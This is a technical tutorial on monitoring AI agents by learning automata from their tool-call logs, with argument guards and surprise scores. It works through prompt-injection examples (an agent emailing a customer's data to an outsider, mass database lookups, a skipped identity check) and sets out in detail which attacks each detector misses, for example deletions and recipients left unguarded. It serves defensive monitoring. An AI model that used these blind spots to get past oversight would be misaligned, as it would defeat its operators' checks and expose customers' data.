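When the log doesn't mark batches, the operator has to infer which calls are interchangeable. Liu and colleagues arrange the tools in levels and treat two tools as interchangeable if they are on the same level and appear in both orders in the normal runs. For example, their clinic agent may send a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort to either orthopaedics or psychiatry first. They then split such a run into units, each with the shared opening steps and one department. This removes the arbitrary order, but also the record of which departments were queried together.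 A run that queried all 18 departments available to the agent would split into 18 units, each of which could pass the structural check.

### From an action to a symbol

Cho and colleagues turn log entries into symbols by applying fixed rules in order of priority. If a message contains a tool call, its symbol is the name of the function. Otherwise the symbol comes from an action tag, such as CLICK in a web agent's log, or, if there is no tag, from the command in a block of code. For all other messages, the symbol combines the sender's role with the type of content. The alphabets range from 6 symbols, for operating mobile phones, to 42, for telecom support with tools for network diagnostics, SIM cards and billing. For SWE-agent, they first grouped 175 raw commands into seven categories, such as search, edit and execute. Combined with suffixes for the type of message, these categories gave 24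 symbols.

Somebody should read through the resulting alphabet. Of SWE-agent's 24 symbols, 17 are rare, and Cho and colleagues trace a number of rare states to variants in how their rules parsed tool output. One is labelled "user:versioneer". A new symbol of this kind would set off an alarm even if only the format of some output had changed.

The table below compares three levels of detail for the support agent. With $n$ symbols plus start and end markers, a directly-follows automaton has $(n+1)^2$ possible transitions.

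| What the symbol contains | Symbols | Possible transitions | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 5 | 36 | All arguments and results |
| Tool name and, for emails, whether the recipient is inside or outside the company | 6 | 49 | Which outsider receives the email |
| Tool name and whether the call succeeded | 10 | 121 | Who receives the email and whose record the agent fetches |

The second alphabet would expose an agent that suddenly writes to the company's finance department, but not run (d), because the customer and the attacker are both outside the company. The third alphabet can expose run (c), with its 40 lookups, if the cause is harmless, but not if it is theft. If the agent is stuck in a loop because the database keeps failing, the run contains consecutive failed lookups, and even a directly-follows automaton will flag it, assuming that all lookups in the training traces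 succeeded. If somebody is copying the database, all 40 lookups succeed and the automaton accepts them.

Another disadvantage of outcomes is that the gateway receives them only after the call has taken effect. Giving each tool reply its own entry in the trace, as Cho and colleagues do, avoids this. But if all replies share one symbol, a directly-follows automaton keeps no record of which tool came before. The support agent's most common trace becomes read, reply, summarise, reply, email, reply, close, reply. Run (b) becomes read, reply, email, reply, close, reply. Every transition in run (b) is now normal, including the one from reply to email, so the automaton accepts the attack that it rejected with the plain tool names. In one of Cho and colleagues' retail automata, a single state, presumably the one after a reply, leads to 16 of the 18 symbols. Using a longer window, leaving out the replies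 or adding the tool's name to each reply solves the problem.

Replies also make traces look more predictable than the agent's choices are. In the SWE-smith dataset of software repairs, the most common symbol accounts for half of all steps, as expected if every second entry is a reply. Knowing whether a call or a reply comes next then removes one bit of uncertainty. Cho and colleagues report that knowing the previous symbol reduces uncertainty about the next one by 1.35 bits on this dataset, so the alternation between calls and replies may explain most of the reduction.

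### Does the level of detail matter?

Cho and colleagues tested four levels of detail, but the three finer ones produced the same alphabets on the two datasets for which they give full results. The test therefore compares the default with the coarsest level, which records only who sent each message. They measured how well each alphabet could be used to predict that a run would fail at its task. Their measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one (0.5 is chance). The AUROC rose from 0.688 with 4 symbols to 0.692 with 9 on SWE-smith, and fell from 0.663 with 2 symbols to 0.659 with 18 on SWE-agent.

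On four of the twelve datasets, the finer alphabet scored between 0.05 and 0.20 higher than the coarse one, which had at most three symbols in each case. On the other eight, the difference was less than 0.05. The four include the phone dataset, whose finer alphabet contains the symbols COMPLETE and INCOMPLETE, which are the outcome the test was meant to predict.

Replay fitness, the share of steps in new runs that the automaton can follow, was at least 0.999 at every level of detail. This is weak evidence that the level doesn't matter, because a coarser alphabet makes runs easier to follow, and an automaton with a single symbol and a loop would follow every run. Predicting failure is also a different task from detecting attacks. If the symbols record only who sent each message, run (b) looks like a short but ordinary run. The results suggest that an operator who wants to predict failures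 can start with tool names instead of working for weeks on a finer alphabet.

### Guards on arguments

An alphabet is finite, so symbols can't represent every amount, address or text. Dang adds guards that check each call's arguments. A call must match a transition from the current state, and its arguments must resemble those seen on that transition in normal runs. Numbers, categories and text have different guards.

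For a number with the observed values $x_1, \ldots, x_m$, the guard is a widened interval:

$$x_{\min} - \varepsilon\,|x_{\min}| \;\le\; v \;\le\; x_{\max} + \varepsilon\,|x_{\max}|$$

Here $v$ is the new value and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 by default. If normal lookups returned between 1 and 20 records, the guard accepts limits from 0.95 to 21 and blocks a lookup with a limit of 500.

Some widening is necessary because the next normal value may be a new extreme. If the $m$ recorded values and the new one come independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, and each is equally likely to be the smallest. The new value therefore falls outside the old range with probability $2/(m+1)$. The support agent sent 98 emails after a summary, so an unwidened guard on a number in those emails would reject about 2% of normal emails. But only 8 lookups directly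 followed another lookup, so a guard on that transition would reject about 22% of normal lookups. Learning a separate guard for each transition makes the guards more specific but leaves fewer examples for each.

Dang's margin depends on the size of the numbers rather than their spread. For example, customer numbers between 48,000 and 48,100 would produce an interval from 45,600 to 50,505, which includes thousands of other customers. Identifiers should count as categories even when they consist of digits.

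For a category, the guard accepts exactly the observed values:

$$v \in \{v_1, \ldots, v_m\}$$

For text, Dang uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of 384 numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Let $e_j$ be the list for the $j$-th observed text. The guard consists of a centre and a radius:

$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j, \qquad r = \max_j D(e_j, \bar{e}) + \varepsilon$$

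The profiler scales the centre to length 1. $D$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, and $\varepsilon$ is again 0.05. The guard accepts a new text with embedding $e$ if $D(e, \bar{e}) \le r$. For example, in two dimensions, three texts at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees have their centre at 20 degrees. The largest distance from the centre is $1 - \cos 20°$, or about 0.06. Adding $\varepsilon$ gives an $r$ of about 0.11, so the guard accepts everything within 27 degrees of the centre. If the operator changes the embedding model, the profiler has to recompute all these centres.

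### Catching run (d)

No automaton over tool names can flag run (d) without also flagging the 60 training traces with the same sequence, however long its window or accurate its probabilities. To distinguish run (d) from those traces, the detector has to examine the recipient's address.

The three guards do not work well when applied directly to the address. An exact list of the addresses in the 98 training emails would block the first email to every new customer, and a similarity guard wide enough to accept new customers would probably accept the attacker too. A normal email goes to the customer who opened the ticket. The gateway can check whether the recipient is that customer and record the result, yes or no, as an additional argument. If it was yes in all 98 training emails, the set of allowed values is {yes}, and the guard blocks run (d). This guard would not stop an attacker who opened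 the ticket and received somebody else's data in the reply, because the address would be correct and the harm would be in the text.

Liu and colleagues learn relations between calls from examples. If one normal run goes from knee pain to orthopaedics and another from arm pain to orthopaedics, a language model merges them into a rule that allows the referral for either symptom. This is practical for a moderate number of symptoms and departments, but it is easier for a developer to write the rule about the recipient than for a model to learn it from thousands of address pairs.

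For sensitive arguments such as file paths, addresses and account numbers, exact lists are safer than similarity. Even if an argument had the same value in every training run, the added 0.05 gives the text guard a radius of 0.05 (an angle of 18 degrees), so it accepts other texts. This is reasonable for the wording of a summary but not for a path, where one changed character can point to a different file. Dang therefore requires exact matches for arguments whose names fit certain patterns. This reduced successful evasions by synonyms from 18% to 0.4% in one test, which assumed that the list of patterns was complete.

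That assumption is easy to violate. Dang's example patterns cover names ending in "_path" or "_query", but the recipient in Dang's example attack is an argument called "to". An operator who copied only those two patterns would leave the recipient to the similarity guard. But exact matching for every search query would block most legitimate searches, so somebody has to go through the arguments one by one.

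### How many runs are enough

The choice of alphabet also affects how many runs the operator needs. The bound from the previous section, $N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$ with $p$ for $p_{\min}$, gave $100 \times \ln(51/0.05)$, or 693 runs, for SWE-agent. Doubling the number of transitions $r$ would add only $100 \times \ln 2$, or 69 runs, because $r$ is inside the logarithm. Halving $p$ would double the total. A finer alphabet is expensive mainly because it divides common transitions into rarer ones. With tool names alone, the support agent needs 260 runs. Suppose the operator gives lookups that find nothing their own symbol, and this adds three transitions, the rarest of which occurs in one run in 200. The requirement rises to $200 \times \ln(12/0.05)$, or about 1,100 runs. (The same arithmetic determines how soon a rare attack in the log becomes part of the model.)

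The figure of 693 is probably too low for SWE-agent itself. Cho and colleagues call the bound conservative because replay fitness levels off early, reaching 0.99 after 240 traces. But they report that rare commands kept appearing until about 1,200 traces. A transition that occurs in 1% of runs would have about a six-in-a-million chance of not appearing in 1,200 traces, so some true transitions must be considerably rarer than 1%.

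Fitness is also a poor guide for a detector that raises an alarm at the first unknown transition. SWE-agent's runs average 87 steps, so if the automaton fails to follow one step in 1,000, as many as 8.7% of runs could raise an alarm. Dang describes 500 traces as a sparse lower bound and recommends about ten times as many before a gateway starts blocking calls.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

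The operator can estimate how often new runs will contain an unseen transition from the traces alone, without guessing $p$. The leave-one-out estimate is the share of recorded runs that contain a transition found in no other run. A model trained on all the other runs would lack that transition. If 4 of 500 runs have one, about 0.8% of new runs should contain an unseen transition. If the runs are independent draws from one distribution, any of the 500 was equally likely to come last, so this share is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a run contains a transition absent from the 499 before it.

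With only four such runs, the estimate is rough, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.2% and 2%. For the support agent, the estimate is zero because even the rarest transition, from summarise to close, occurs in two runs. Even if the true rate were 3%, there would be no such run about one time in twenty.

The estimate can be too low when runs are related. If the two runs without an email came from the same fault on the same afternoon, leaving out only one makes it look familiar because the other remains. Leaving out the whole afternoon raises the estimate to 2 of 100, or 2%. An operator who suspects that runs are related can leave out entire days or customers.

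The same method can test an encoding before anyone builds a detector on it. In the SWE-agent data, 82% of traces have a sequence that no other trace shares, so a detector that accepted only complete training sequences would flag roughly 82% of normal runs. For a list of allowed values, the operator estimates the share of normal calls it would block by counting the calls whose value occurs in no other run. If the support agent's 98 emails went to 98 different customers, the estimate is 100%, and a list of exact addresses would block almost every legitimate reply.

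## Learning an automaton from the recorded runs

Once every run is a sequence of symbols, a learning algorithm can turn the sequences into an automaton. Most algorithms start from a prefix tree, which accepts only the recorded sequences, and then merge some of its states so that the automaton accepts other runs too. The algorithms differ in which states they merge. No merging rule is right for every language (Gold's theorem), so each rule is a guess about which unseen runs are normal.

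### The prefix tree

The algorithm builds a prefix tree one run at a time. It follows the run from the start state for as long as a matching transition exists, then adds a new state for each remaining action. Each distinct beginning of a run has its own state, with a count of the runs that reached it. The tree for the support agent's 100 traces has 14 states. The table below lists ten of them, and the other four are the states where the four sequences end.

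| Actions so far | Runs | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | read 100 |
| read | 100 | summarise 62, lookup 38 |
| read, summarise | 62 | email 60, close 2 |
| read, summarise, email | 60 | close 60 |
| read, lookup | 38 | summarise 30, lookup 8 |
| read, lookup, summarise | 30 | email 30 |
| read, lookup, summarise, email | 30 | close 30 |
| read, lookup, lookup | 8 | summarise 8 |
| read, lookup, lookup, summarise | 8 | email 8 |
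| read, lookup, lookup, summarise, email | 8 | close 8 |

The tree rejects run (a), the harmless one (read, lookup, summarise, close), because the only transition from the state after "read, lookup, summarise" is for email. The training runs are only weak evidence that (a) is abnormal. Of the 62 runs without a lookup, 2 skipped the email. If runs with a lookup skipped it at the same rate, there would be a 29% chance of seeing no skips in the 38 recorded. The tree also rejects (b), with its email straight after the read, and (c), with its 40 lookups. It accepts (d), as does every other model of tool names that accepts the training traces.

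Merging two states replaces them with one state that has the transitions of both. If the new state has two transitions with the same symbol, the algorithm also merges their targets to keep the automaton deterministic. A merge can add runs to the language but never removes any. There are about 191 million ways to divide 14 states into groups. The coarsest puts them all in one group, and the resulting automaton accepts every sequence of the five tools.

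Some merges make the automaton smaller without making it accept anything new. In the tree above, the three states that follow an email have identical futures, because in each case the agent closes the ticket and stops. Merging every set of states with identical futures reduces the tree from 14 states to 8, but the automaton still accepts only the four recorded sequences. In a web article that accompanies *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho and colleagues describe their method as this kind of merge, but the algorithm in the paper uses a different rule, which does generalise. A developer who followed the article would get a detector that rejects run (a).

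### Short windows, from Unix system calls

The idea of describing normal behaviour by short windows of actions comes from work on Unix programs. A Unix program has to make a system call to the operating system to open a file or send data over a network, much as an agent has to call a tool. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) defined a program's normal behaviour by short-range correlations between its system calls. In the first experiments, this definition was stable as long as standard programs behaved normally, and it detected several common intrusions involving the mail program sendmail and the printing program lpr.

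*Modeling System Calls for IDS* distinguishes two versions of Forrest's method, one based on look-ahead pairs and the other on contiguous sequences. A look-ahead pair records that one action occurred a certain number of places after another, whatever came between. A contiguous sequence records every action in a window, in order. With five tools and windows of six actions, there are at most 125 different pairs but 15,625 different windows, so the pairs need less storage and fewer training runs.

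The drawback is that pairs from different runs can combine into a window that never occurred. For the support agent, pairs within three actions give the same verdicts as windows of three, and both reject run (a) because "close" never came two places after "lookup". If some normal runs also contained lookup, email, close, the pair model would accept run (a) because every pair in it would have appeared in a normal run, but the window model would still reject it.

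A window model is also a merged prefix tree: windows of $k$ actions merge all states that share their last $k-1$ actions. Windows of three reduce the support agent's tree to nine states, but the automaton still accepts only the four recorded sequences. Windows of two accept both (a) and (c), so no window length accepts the harmless run and rejects the 40 lookups.

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour by exercising each program in as many normal modes as they could and by tracing programs in live use. An operator can do the same with an agent. For example, a test ticket from a customer with three accounts would produce a third lookup, which might not occur in live traces for months. These test runs should add permitted transitions but be left out of the counts, because including them would make rare cases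 look more common than they are.

Other researchers tried automata on system calls. In early work, they combined frequent sequences of events into larger units by hand and used these as the alphabet. *Two state based approaches to Program based Anomaly Detection* replaced this with fully automatic methods and compared the results with those of fixed windows. Sekar, Bendre and colleagues (2001), in *A fast automaton-based method for detecting anomalous program behaviors*, noted that earlier research had made it seem that learning automata takes a lot of computation. Their method avoided most of this difficulty by using as the state the place in the program's code that made the call. The learner then doesn't have to guess which states to merge, because two calls share a state exactly when they come from the same place.

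An agent has no such place in its code, since all its tool calls come from the same loop. But some agents run inside software that leads them through named steps, such as "investigate" and "answer". If the log records the current step with each call, the learner can use it as part of the state. A lookup during "answer" would then be an anomaly even though lookups are common during "investigate", and the learner wouldn't need a merging rule to tell the two steps apart.

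### The directly-follows automaton

Cho and colleagues merge all states of the prefix tree that are entered by the same action. The support agent's 14 states fall into six groups: the start and one group for each tool. The two states that follow a lookup become one, and the transition between them becomes a loop, so any number of lookups in a row now counts as normal. The three states that follow a summary also become one. Two runs had closed the ticket straight after a summary, so the merged automaton allows this after any summary, including one that follows a lookup. It therefore accepts (a) and (c) but still rejects (b).

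This is the directly-follows automaton. Using it means assuming that the last action contains everything relevant about the past. That assumption holds for run (a), because whether a reply is necessary depends little on whether the agent consulted the database, but it fails for run (c), where the number of earlier lookups matters.

The automaton always has one more state than there are symbols, and it doesn't depend on the order of the training runs. Counting the pairs of consecutive actions, as in the support agent's transition table, gives the same automaton without building the tree.

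### k-tails

The methods above merge states with similar pasts. In 1972, Alan Biermann and Jerome Feldman proposed comparing futures instead. Their method, $k$-tails, merges two states if the same sequences of up to $k$ further actions can follow them, where the end of the run counts as an action.

With $k = 1$, the states after "read" and after "read, lookup" have the same tails, because a lookup or a summary can come next in both. Merging them creates a state with two transitions for lookup and two for summarise. Merging the targets of matching transitions until the automaton is deterministic again adds the state after two lookups to the merged state and combines the three states after a summary into one. The result has five states and accepts the same language as the directly-follows automaton, which has separate states for "read" and "lookup".

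With $k = 2$, the states after "read" and after "read, lookup" no longer match. After "read", a run can reach "close" in two steps, through a summary, but no recorded run did this after "read, lookup". The only states that still merge are those with identical complete futures, so the automaton accepts only the four recorded sequences, whereas with $k = 1$ it accepted any number of lookups.

The method also ignores counts. Only eight runs reached the state after two lookups, and all of them went on to a summary. $k$-tails treats the absence of a third lookup in those eight runs the same as its absence in eight thousand. When few runs have reached a state, they usually include only some of its possible futures, so the state looks different from states it should merge with.

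### ALERGIA

ALERGIA, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, uses the counts to learn a probabilistic automaton. It merges two states if chance could explain the difference between the frequencies of their next actions.

Suppose $n_1$ runs reached one state and $f_1$ of them continued with a particular action, and that $n_2$ and $f_2$ are the same counts for another state. The states pass the test for this action if

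$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)$$

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. In $n$ independent trials, the observed share of an outcome differs from its true probability by more than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The right-hand side is the sum of the two states' margins. A smaller $\alpha$ widens the margins, so the algorithm merges more states.

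The algorithm works as follows.

1. Build the prefix tree with its counts, and keep the start state.
2. Take the next state that a transition from a kept state leads to, and compare it with each kept state in turn.
3. Apply the test to every possible next action and to stopping. If the states pass, compare the states that each shared action leads to, and continue down the tree.
4. If every comparison passes, merge the two states and add their counts. If the new state matches none of the kept states, keep it as well.
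5. Repeat until every remaining state is a kept one.

For the support agent, we can compare the states after "read" and after "read, lookup" at $\alpha = 0.05$, which makes the square root on the right 1.36. Of the 100 runs in the first state, 38 continued with a lookup, a share of 0.38. Of the 38 runs in the second state, 8 continued with a lookup, a share of 0.21. The shares differ by 0.17, which is below the bound of $1.36 \times (1/\sqrt{100} + 1/\sqrt{38})$, or 0.36. The shares of "summarise" also differ by 0.17, and no run stopped in either state, so the two states pass the test.

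Before merging them, the algorithm has to compare their successors.

| States compared | Runs | Largest difference | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| after "read" and after "read, lookup" | 100 and 38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| the same two histories, each followed by a summary | 62 and 30 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| the same two histories, each followed by a lookup | 38 and 8 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| one and two lookups, each followed by a summary | 30 and 8 | 0 | 0.73 |

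Further down the tree, the shares are identical, so the algorithm merges the states and their successors. The merged state has a loop for lookup, and the automaton accepts runs (a) and (c). It still rejects (b), because no email ever came directly after a read or a lookup. The merge also pools the counts, giving the new state 146 decisions, 46 of them for a lookup. The probability of a lookup is therefore 32% at every stage, whereas in the directly-follows automaton it is 38% after a read and 17% after a lookup.

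The test is unreliable for states with few visits, as the next steps show. Only two runs ended with read, summarise, close. When the algorithm compares their final state with the start state, the shares of runs that stop there differ by 1, because all runs stop in the final state and none stop in the start state. But with two runs the bound is $1.36 \times (1/\sqrt{2} + 1/\sqrt{100})$, or 1.10, and no difference between shares can exceed 1. The states therefore pass the test, and ALERGIA merges them. The automaton now allows an agent that closes a ticket without an email to read another ticket and continue in the same run, which never happened in the traces. With three such runs, the bound would be 0.92 and ALERGIA would not merge the states. Developers can prevent such merges by excluding states with few visits from the test.

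More traces make the bound tighter. With 1,000 traces in the same proportions, the bound for the states after "read" and after "read, lookup" falls from 0.36 to 0.11, and ALERGIA keeps them apart. But it still merges the states after one and after two lookups, because their difference of 0.21 is just below the bound of 0.22. The learned automaton therefore accepts run (c) until there are about 1,100 traces, although the absence of a third lookup in 1,000 traces is already strong evidence of a limit. The Hoeffding test needs the extra traces because its inequality holds for every possible probability, which makes the bound very conservative for shares near 0 or 1.

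### Learners that need bad examples

RPNI, published by José Oncina and Pedro García in 1992, tries merging states in a fixed order and keeps each merge unless the resulting automaton would accept a known negative example. Without negative examples, the textbook algorithm keeps every merge and ends with a single state that accepts every sequence.

A single bad example changes the outcome. If the operator labels run (b) as forbidden, RPNI learns a two-state automaton from the 100 traces. This automaton allows an email only directly after a summary, and only an email or "close" may follow a summary. It allows almost everything else, including closing a ticket before reading it. Its reason for rejecting the bad run is sensible, but it captures little else about the agent's normal order because there were no other bad runs to reject.

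Evidence-driven merging, which Kevin Lang and colleagues described in 1998, starts with the merge that has the most supporting evidence. A merge's evidence score rises when it combines states with the same label, accepted or rejected. According to Cho and colleagues, without rejected examples every merge scores zero, and the algorithm joins all states into one.

An operator with a collection of reviewed bad runs could use these methods, but the collection would need to cover many kinds of mistakes.

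### Parallel and nested calls

Process discovery, a field that reconstructs business processes from event logs, often produces Petri nets instead of automata. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and an action can occur when each place leading into it holds a token. If four lookups must finish, in any order, before the summary, a Petri net needs only one branch per lookup, whereas an automaton needs 16 states to track which have finished. In practice, the nets often permit too much. Cho and colleagues ran three standard algorithms on ten agent datasets. The Alpha Miner's nets could follow only 5% to 63% of the steps. Those from the Heuristic Miner and the Inductive Miner followed at least 95%, but their average precision, roughly the share of the permitted behaviour that the log supports, was only 0.45 and 0.25. Some work also applies automata learning to process discovery. Zekeng Ndadji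 (2026), in *Formal Grammars in Business Process Management*, describes how Alkhammash and colleagues learned directly-follows graphs with ALERGIA and tuned its parameters with a genetic algorithm. Their graphs were smaller and more accurate than the Inductive Miner's. But none of the grammar-learning studies in the review formally treats noise, missing events or changes in the process over time.

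Nested data need a learner with a stack. *A Grammatical Inference Approach to Language-Based Anomaly Detection in XML* (Lampesberger, 2013) describes one for XML documents, where opening and closing tags must match. The learner builds a version of the prefix tree with a stack and merges two states if they agree on the last $l$ tags still open and the last $k$ elements completed at the current level. Treating "call" and "return" as tags would let the same method learn the runs of sub-agents. With $l = 2$, what counts as normal for a sub-agent could depend on its caller, which separate automata for each agent can't express. The method also replaces text with one of 44 data types, such as a date or a whole number, so it could check the structure of arguments too. Lampesberger presented the method as work in progress and did not evaluate it against attacks. In first experiments, the data types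 were sometimes too coarse.

### The learners on real agent traces

Cho and colleagues compared several of these learners on twelve public datasets of agent runs. They trained each on the same sequences, without negative examples, and tested it on the 20% of runs they held back. The table gives the number of states for six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Directly-follows | ALERGIA | k-tails, k = 1 | k-tails, k = 2 | RPNI |
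|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (software repair) | 10 | 10 | 23 | 54 | 11,631 |
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 25 | 35 | 75 | 333 | 59,510 |
| WebArena (websites) | 25 | 149 | 25 | 164 | 382 |
| AgentNet (desktop programs) | 25 | 45 | 25 | 1,544 | 62,495 |
| tau2-bench, airline support | 18 | 23 | 38 | 732 | 6,506 |
| tau2-bench, telecom support | 43 | 75 | 211 | timed out | 63,897 |

The directly-follows automata had a replay fitness of at least 0.997 on all twelve datasets. ALERGIA reached about the same fitness with 1.0 to 6.0 times as many states. Its automata were as small as the directly-follows ones on datasets with few traces but tended to be larger on datasets with more. Cho and colleagues attribute this to its merge test becoming stricter as the counts grow, as in the example with 1,000 traces. $k$-tails with $k = 2$ fell to a fitness of 0.773 on the airline data, so it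 would flag many normal runs.

The large numbers for RPNI are due mostly to Cho and colleagues' own version of the algorithm. Without negative examples, standard RPNI merges everything, but their version leaves the prefix tree nearly intact. It reached the 120-second time limit on most datasets. For SWE-agent, the table lists 59,510 states, exactly the number they give for the prefix tree itself. The comparison therefore shows how much smaller the directly-follows automaton is than an unmerged tree.

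The directly-follows automata have only 7 to 43 states because the alphabets are small, so their size is not a finding about agents. As expected, the number of states was identical in five random splits of the data, since it can change only if a symbol is missing from the training runs. High fitness alone isn't enough to recommend a model. Evidence-driven merging reached a fitness of 1.000 on every dataset because its single-state automaton accepts everything.

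Tests with altered runs are more informative because they show what a model rejects. For example, RPNI's automaton for WebArena accepted 75% of the shuffled traces, while the directly-follows automaton rejected nearly all of them. Cho and colleagues also made smaller changes to real traces from seven datasets. The directly-follows automata produced the following results.

| Change to the trace | Share rejected, lowest to highest dataset |
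|---|---|
| Replace one action | 77% to 100% |
| Insert one action | 90% to 100% |
| Delete one action | 61% to 98% |
| Swap two neighbouring actions | 93% to 100% |
| Shuffle the last 30% of the trace | 68% to 100% |

Deletions were the hardest single change to detect, especially in the telecom data. A trace can still be normal after a step is deleted. For example, deleting the email from the support agent's most common trace leaves read, summarise, close, which is one of the training sequences. Deleting the final "close" leaves the beginning of a normal run, which the automaton accepts because all its states are accepting. Some of the missed deletions must therefore have produced normal runs, so the true miss rate for anomalies is lower than the rate in the table.

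But an attack can also consist only of a missing step. Suppose a refund agent normally checks a customer's identity, and an attacker injects an instruction to skip the check. If even two legitimate runs skipped it because the customer had already logged in, the directly-follows automaton accepts every refund made without a check. A guard on the refund call that requires either a check or a login would reject refunds that had neither.

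The directly-follows automaton predicts the next action in the same way as a bigram model, which counts how often each symbol follows each other symbol, because the automaton's state is the last symbol. Cho and colleagues found that the two models' predictions agreed to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets when both used a start marker and treated rare events the same way. An operator who already has a bigram model will therefore not detect more by converting it to an automaton. The automaton is still useful because a developer can inspect its states, attach guards to its transitions and see which call broke the usual order.

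Longer histories improve prediction. For SWE-agent, knowing the last action leaves 1.06 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and knowing the last two leaves 0.80. Averaged over five datasets, the directly-follows automaton needed 0.93 bits per action, while a regression model that also used actions further back needed 0.73. But more states don't guarantee better predictions. The RPNI automata needed 3.40 bits, worse than the 2.44 bits for a model that ignores order, because most of their states appeared in too few runs to give reliable probabilities.

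### Choosing a learner

For most operators, the directly-follows automaton is a sensible place to start. Among the models that represent order, it needs the fewest traces. It also has no settings to tune, and people can read it. Computing time isn't a concern, since Cho and colleagues built theirs in at most 110 milliseconds on the datasets they timed.

The directly-follows automaton's main weakness is how it handles loops, but a developer can often fix this without a more complicated learner. Someone who knows the database can set a limit of, say, ten consecutive lookups. With this limit, the automaton accepts the harmless run (a) and rejects both (b) and (c). None of the learners does this on its own from the 100 traces.

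Longer windows are worth trying when order matters over several actions and there are enough traces. The formula for the number of traces can underestimate how many they need. For the support agent, it gives only 270 traces, compared with 260 for windows of two, because it leaves out windows that have not occurred yet, such as the one that makes run (a) look anomalous. An operator can use both models, using the directly-follows automaton to block calls and the longer windows only to mark runs for review.

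The third column of the table below shows which of the runs (a), (b) and (c) each learner rejects after training on the 100 traces.

| Learner | When it treats two points in a run as the same | Rejects | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tree | The entire history is the same | (a), (b), (c) | Agents with a few fixed sequences |
| Directly-follows automaton | The last action is the same | (b) | A first detector, or few traces |
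| Windows of three | The last two actions are the same | (a), (b), (c) | Many traces, and order that matters over several actions |
| k-tails | The same next k actions are possible | (b) with k = 1; all three with k = 2 | Finding equivalent stages when every stage has many runs |
| ALERGIA | The frequencies of what follows are similar | (b) | Thousands of traces, when probabilities matter |
| RPNI and evidence-driven merging | No known bad run rules it out | None without bad examples | A broad collection of labelled bad runs |
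| Process discovery | Depends on the algorithm | Not calculated | Many calls in parallel |
| Learners with a stack | The latest open calls and completed steps are the same | Not calculated | Sub-agents whose normal behaviour depends on the caller |

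## Scoring new runs and setting the alarm threshold

An automaton with transition counts can accept or reject a new run, and the counts also give each step a probability, which we can use to calculate how unusual the run is. For the support agent, the automaton accepts run (c) despite its 40 lookups. The probabilities show that run (c) is unusual, but they barely distinguish the attack in run (b) from a rare harmless run. Someone still has to decide how unusual a run must be to set off an alarm.

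### Acceptance and surprise

The surprise of an action is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. An action with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. A transition that never occurred in training would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise, so Cho and colleagues smooth the estimate:

$$\hat{P}(a \mid q) = \frac{C(q,a) + \alpha}{n(q) + \alpha m}$$

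Here $C(q,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ followed state $q$ in the training runs, $n(q)$ is the total for that state, and $m$ is the number of symbols. With $\alpha = 1$, known as add-one smoothing, every transition counts as if it had occurred once more than it did. The support agent has six symbols, its five tools and the end of the run. Its directly-follows automaton gives these values:

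| Transition | Smoothed probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| start to read | 101/106 | 0.07 |
| read to summarise | 63/106 | 0.75 |
| read to lookup | 39/106 | 1.44 |
| read to email | 1/106 | 6.73 |
| lookup to lookup | 9/52 | 2.53 |
| lookup to summarise | 39/52 | 0.42 |
| summarise to email | 99/106 | 0.10 |
| summarise to close | 3/106 | 5.14 |
| email to close | 99/104 | 0.07 |
| close to end | 101/106 | 0.07 |

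If $s_t$ is the surprise of step $t$, the score of a run with $T$ steps is the average:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \cdots + s_T}{T}$$

The most common run (read, summarise, email, close) has five steps, counting the end, and their surprises add up to 1.06 bits, an average of 0.21 per step. The rare harmless run (read, summarise, close) averages 1.51 bits, because the step from summarise to close occurred only twice in training. Run (b), where the injected instruction makes the agent send an email straight after the read, averages 1.73 bits. Run (c), with 40 lookups, averages 2.24.

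Acceptance catches only (b). Surprise also catches (c), because a second lookup in a row has a probability of only 17%, and this transition occurs 39 times in the run. But the surprise scores of (b) and the rare harmless run differ by only 0.22 bits, because after 100 visits to each state, the smoothed model gives a transition that never occurred a probability of 1/106 and one that occurred twice a probability of 3/106.

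More data widens the gap between the two runs. With 1,000 traces in the same proportions, (b) rises to 2.50 bits, while the harmless run stays at about 1.57. A smaller $\alpha$ has a similar effect. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and the original 100 traces, (b) scores 3.32 bits and the harmless run 1.58. The constant in effect sets the penalty for an unknown transition. If it is very small, any run with an unknown transition scores above all others, so the score largely duplicates the check of whether the automaton accepts the run. It is simpler to use the acceptance check to detect unknown transitions and the score to detect unusual combinations of known ones.

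### Average, maximum and cumulative surprise

In long runs, normal steps dilute the effect of an unusual one on the average. SWE-agent's runs average 87 steps, and a single step with 6.73 bits raises the average of such a run by less than 0.08 bits. An attack that needs only one call would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Scoring a run by the maximum surprise of any single step avoids this dilution but ignores repetition. For the support agent, run (c) has the same maximum as a normal run with two lookups.

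A cumulative score can handle both cases. The usual choice is CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that adds up the surprise above a fixed allowance $\kappa$ per step and never falls below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - \kappa)$$

In the next table, $\kappa$ is 1 bit. The average step in the 100 training traces has a surprise of 0.33 bits, so the score of a normal run soon returns to zero.

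| Run | Accepted | Average | Maximum | Peak of the cumulative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, summarise, email, close; also run (d) | yes | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0 |
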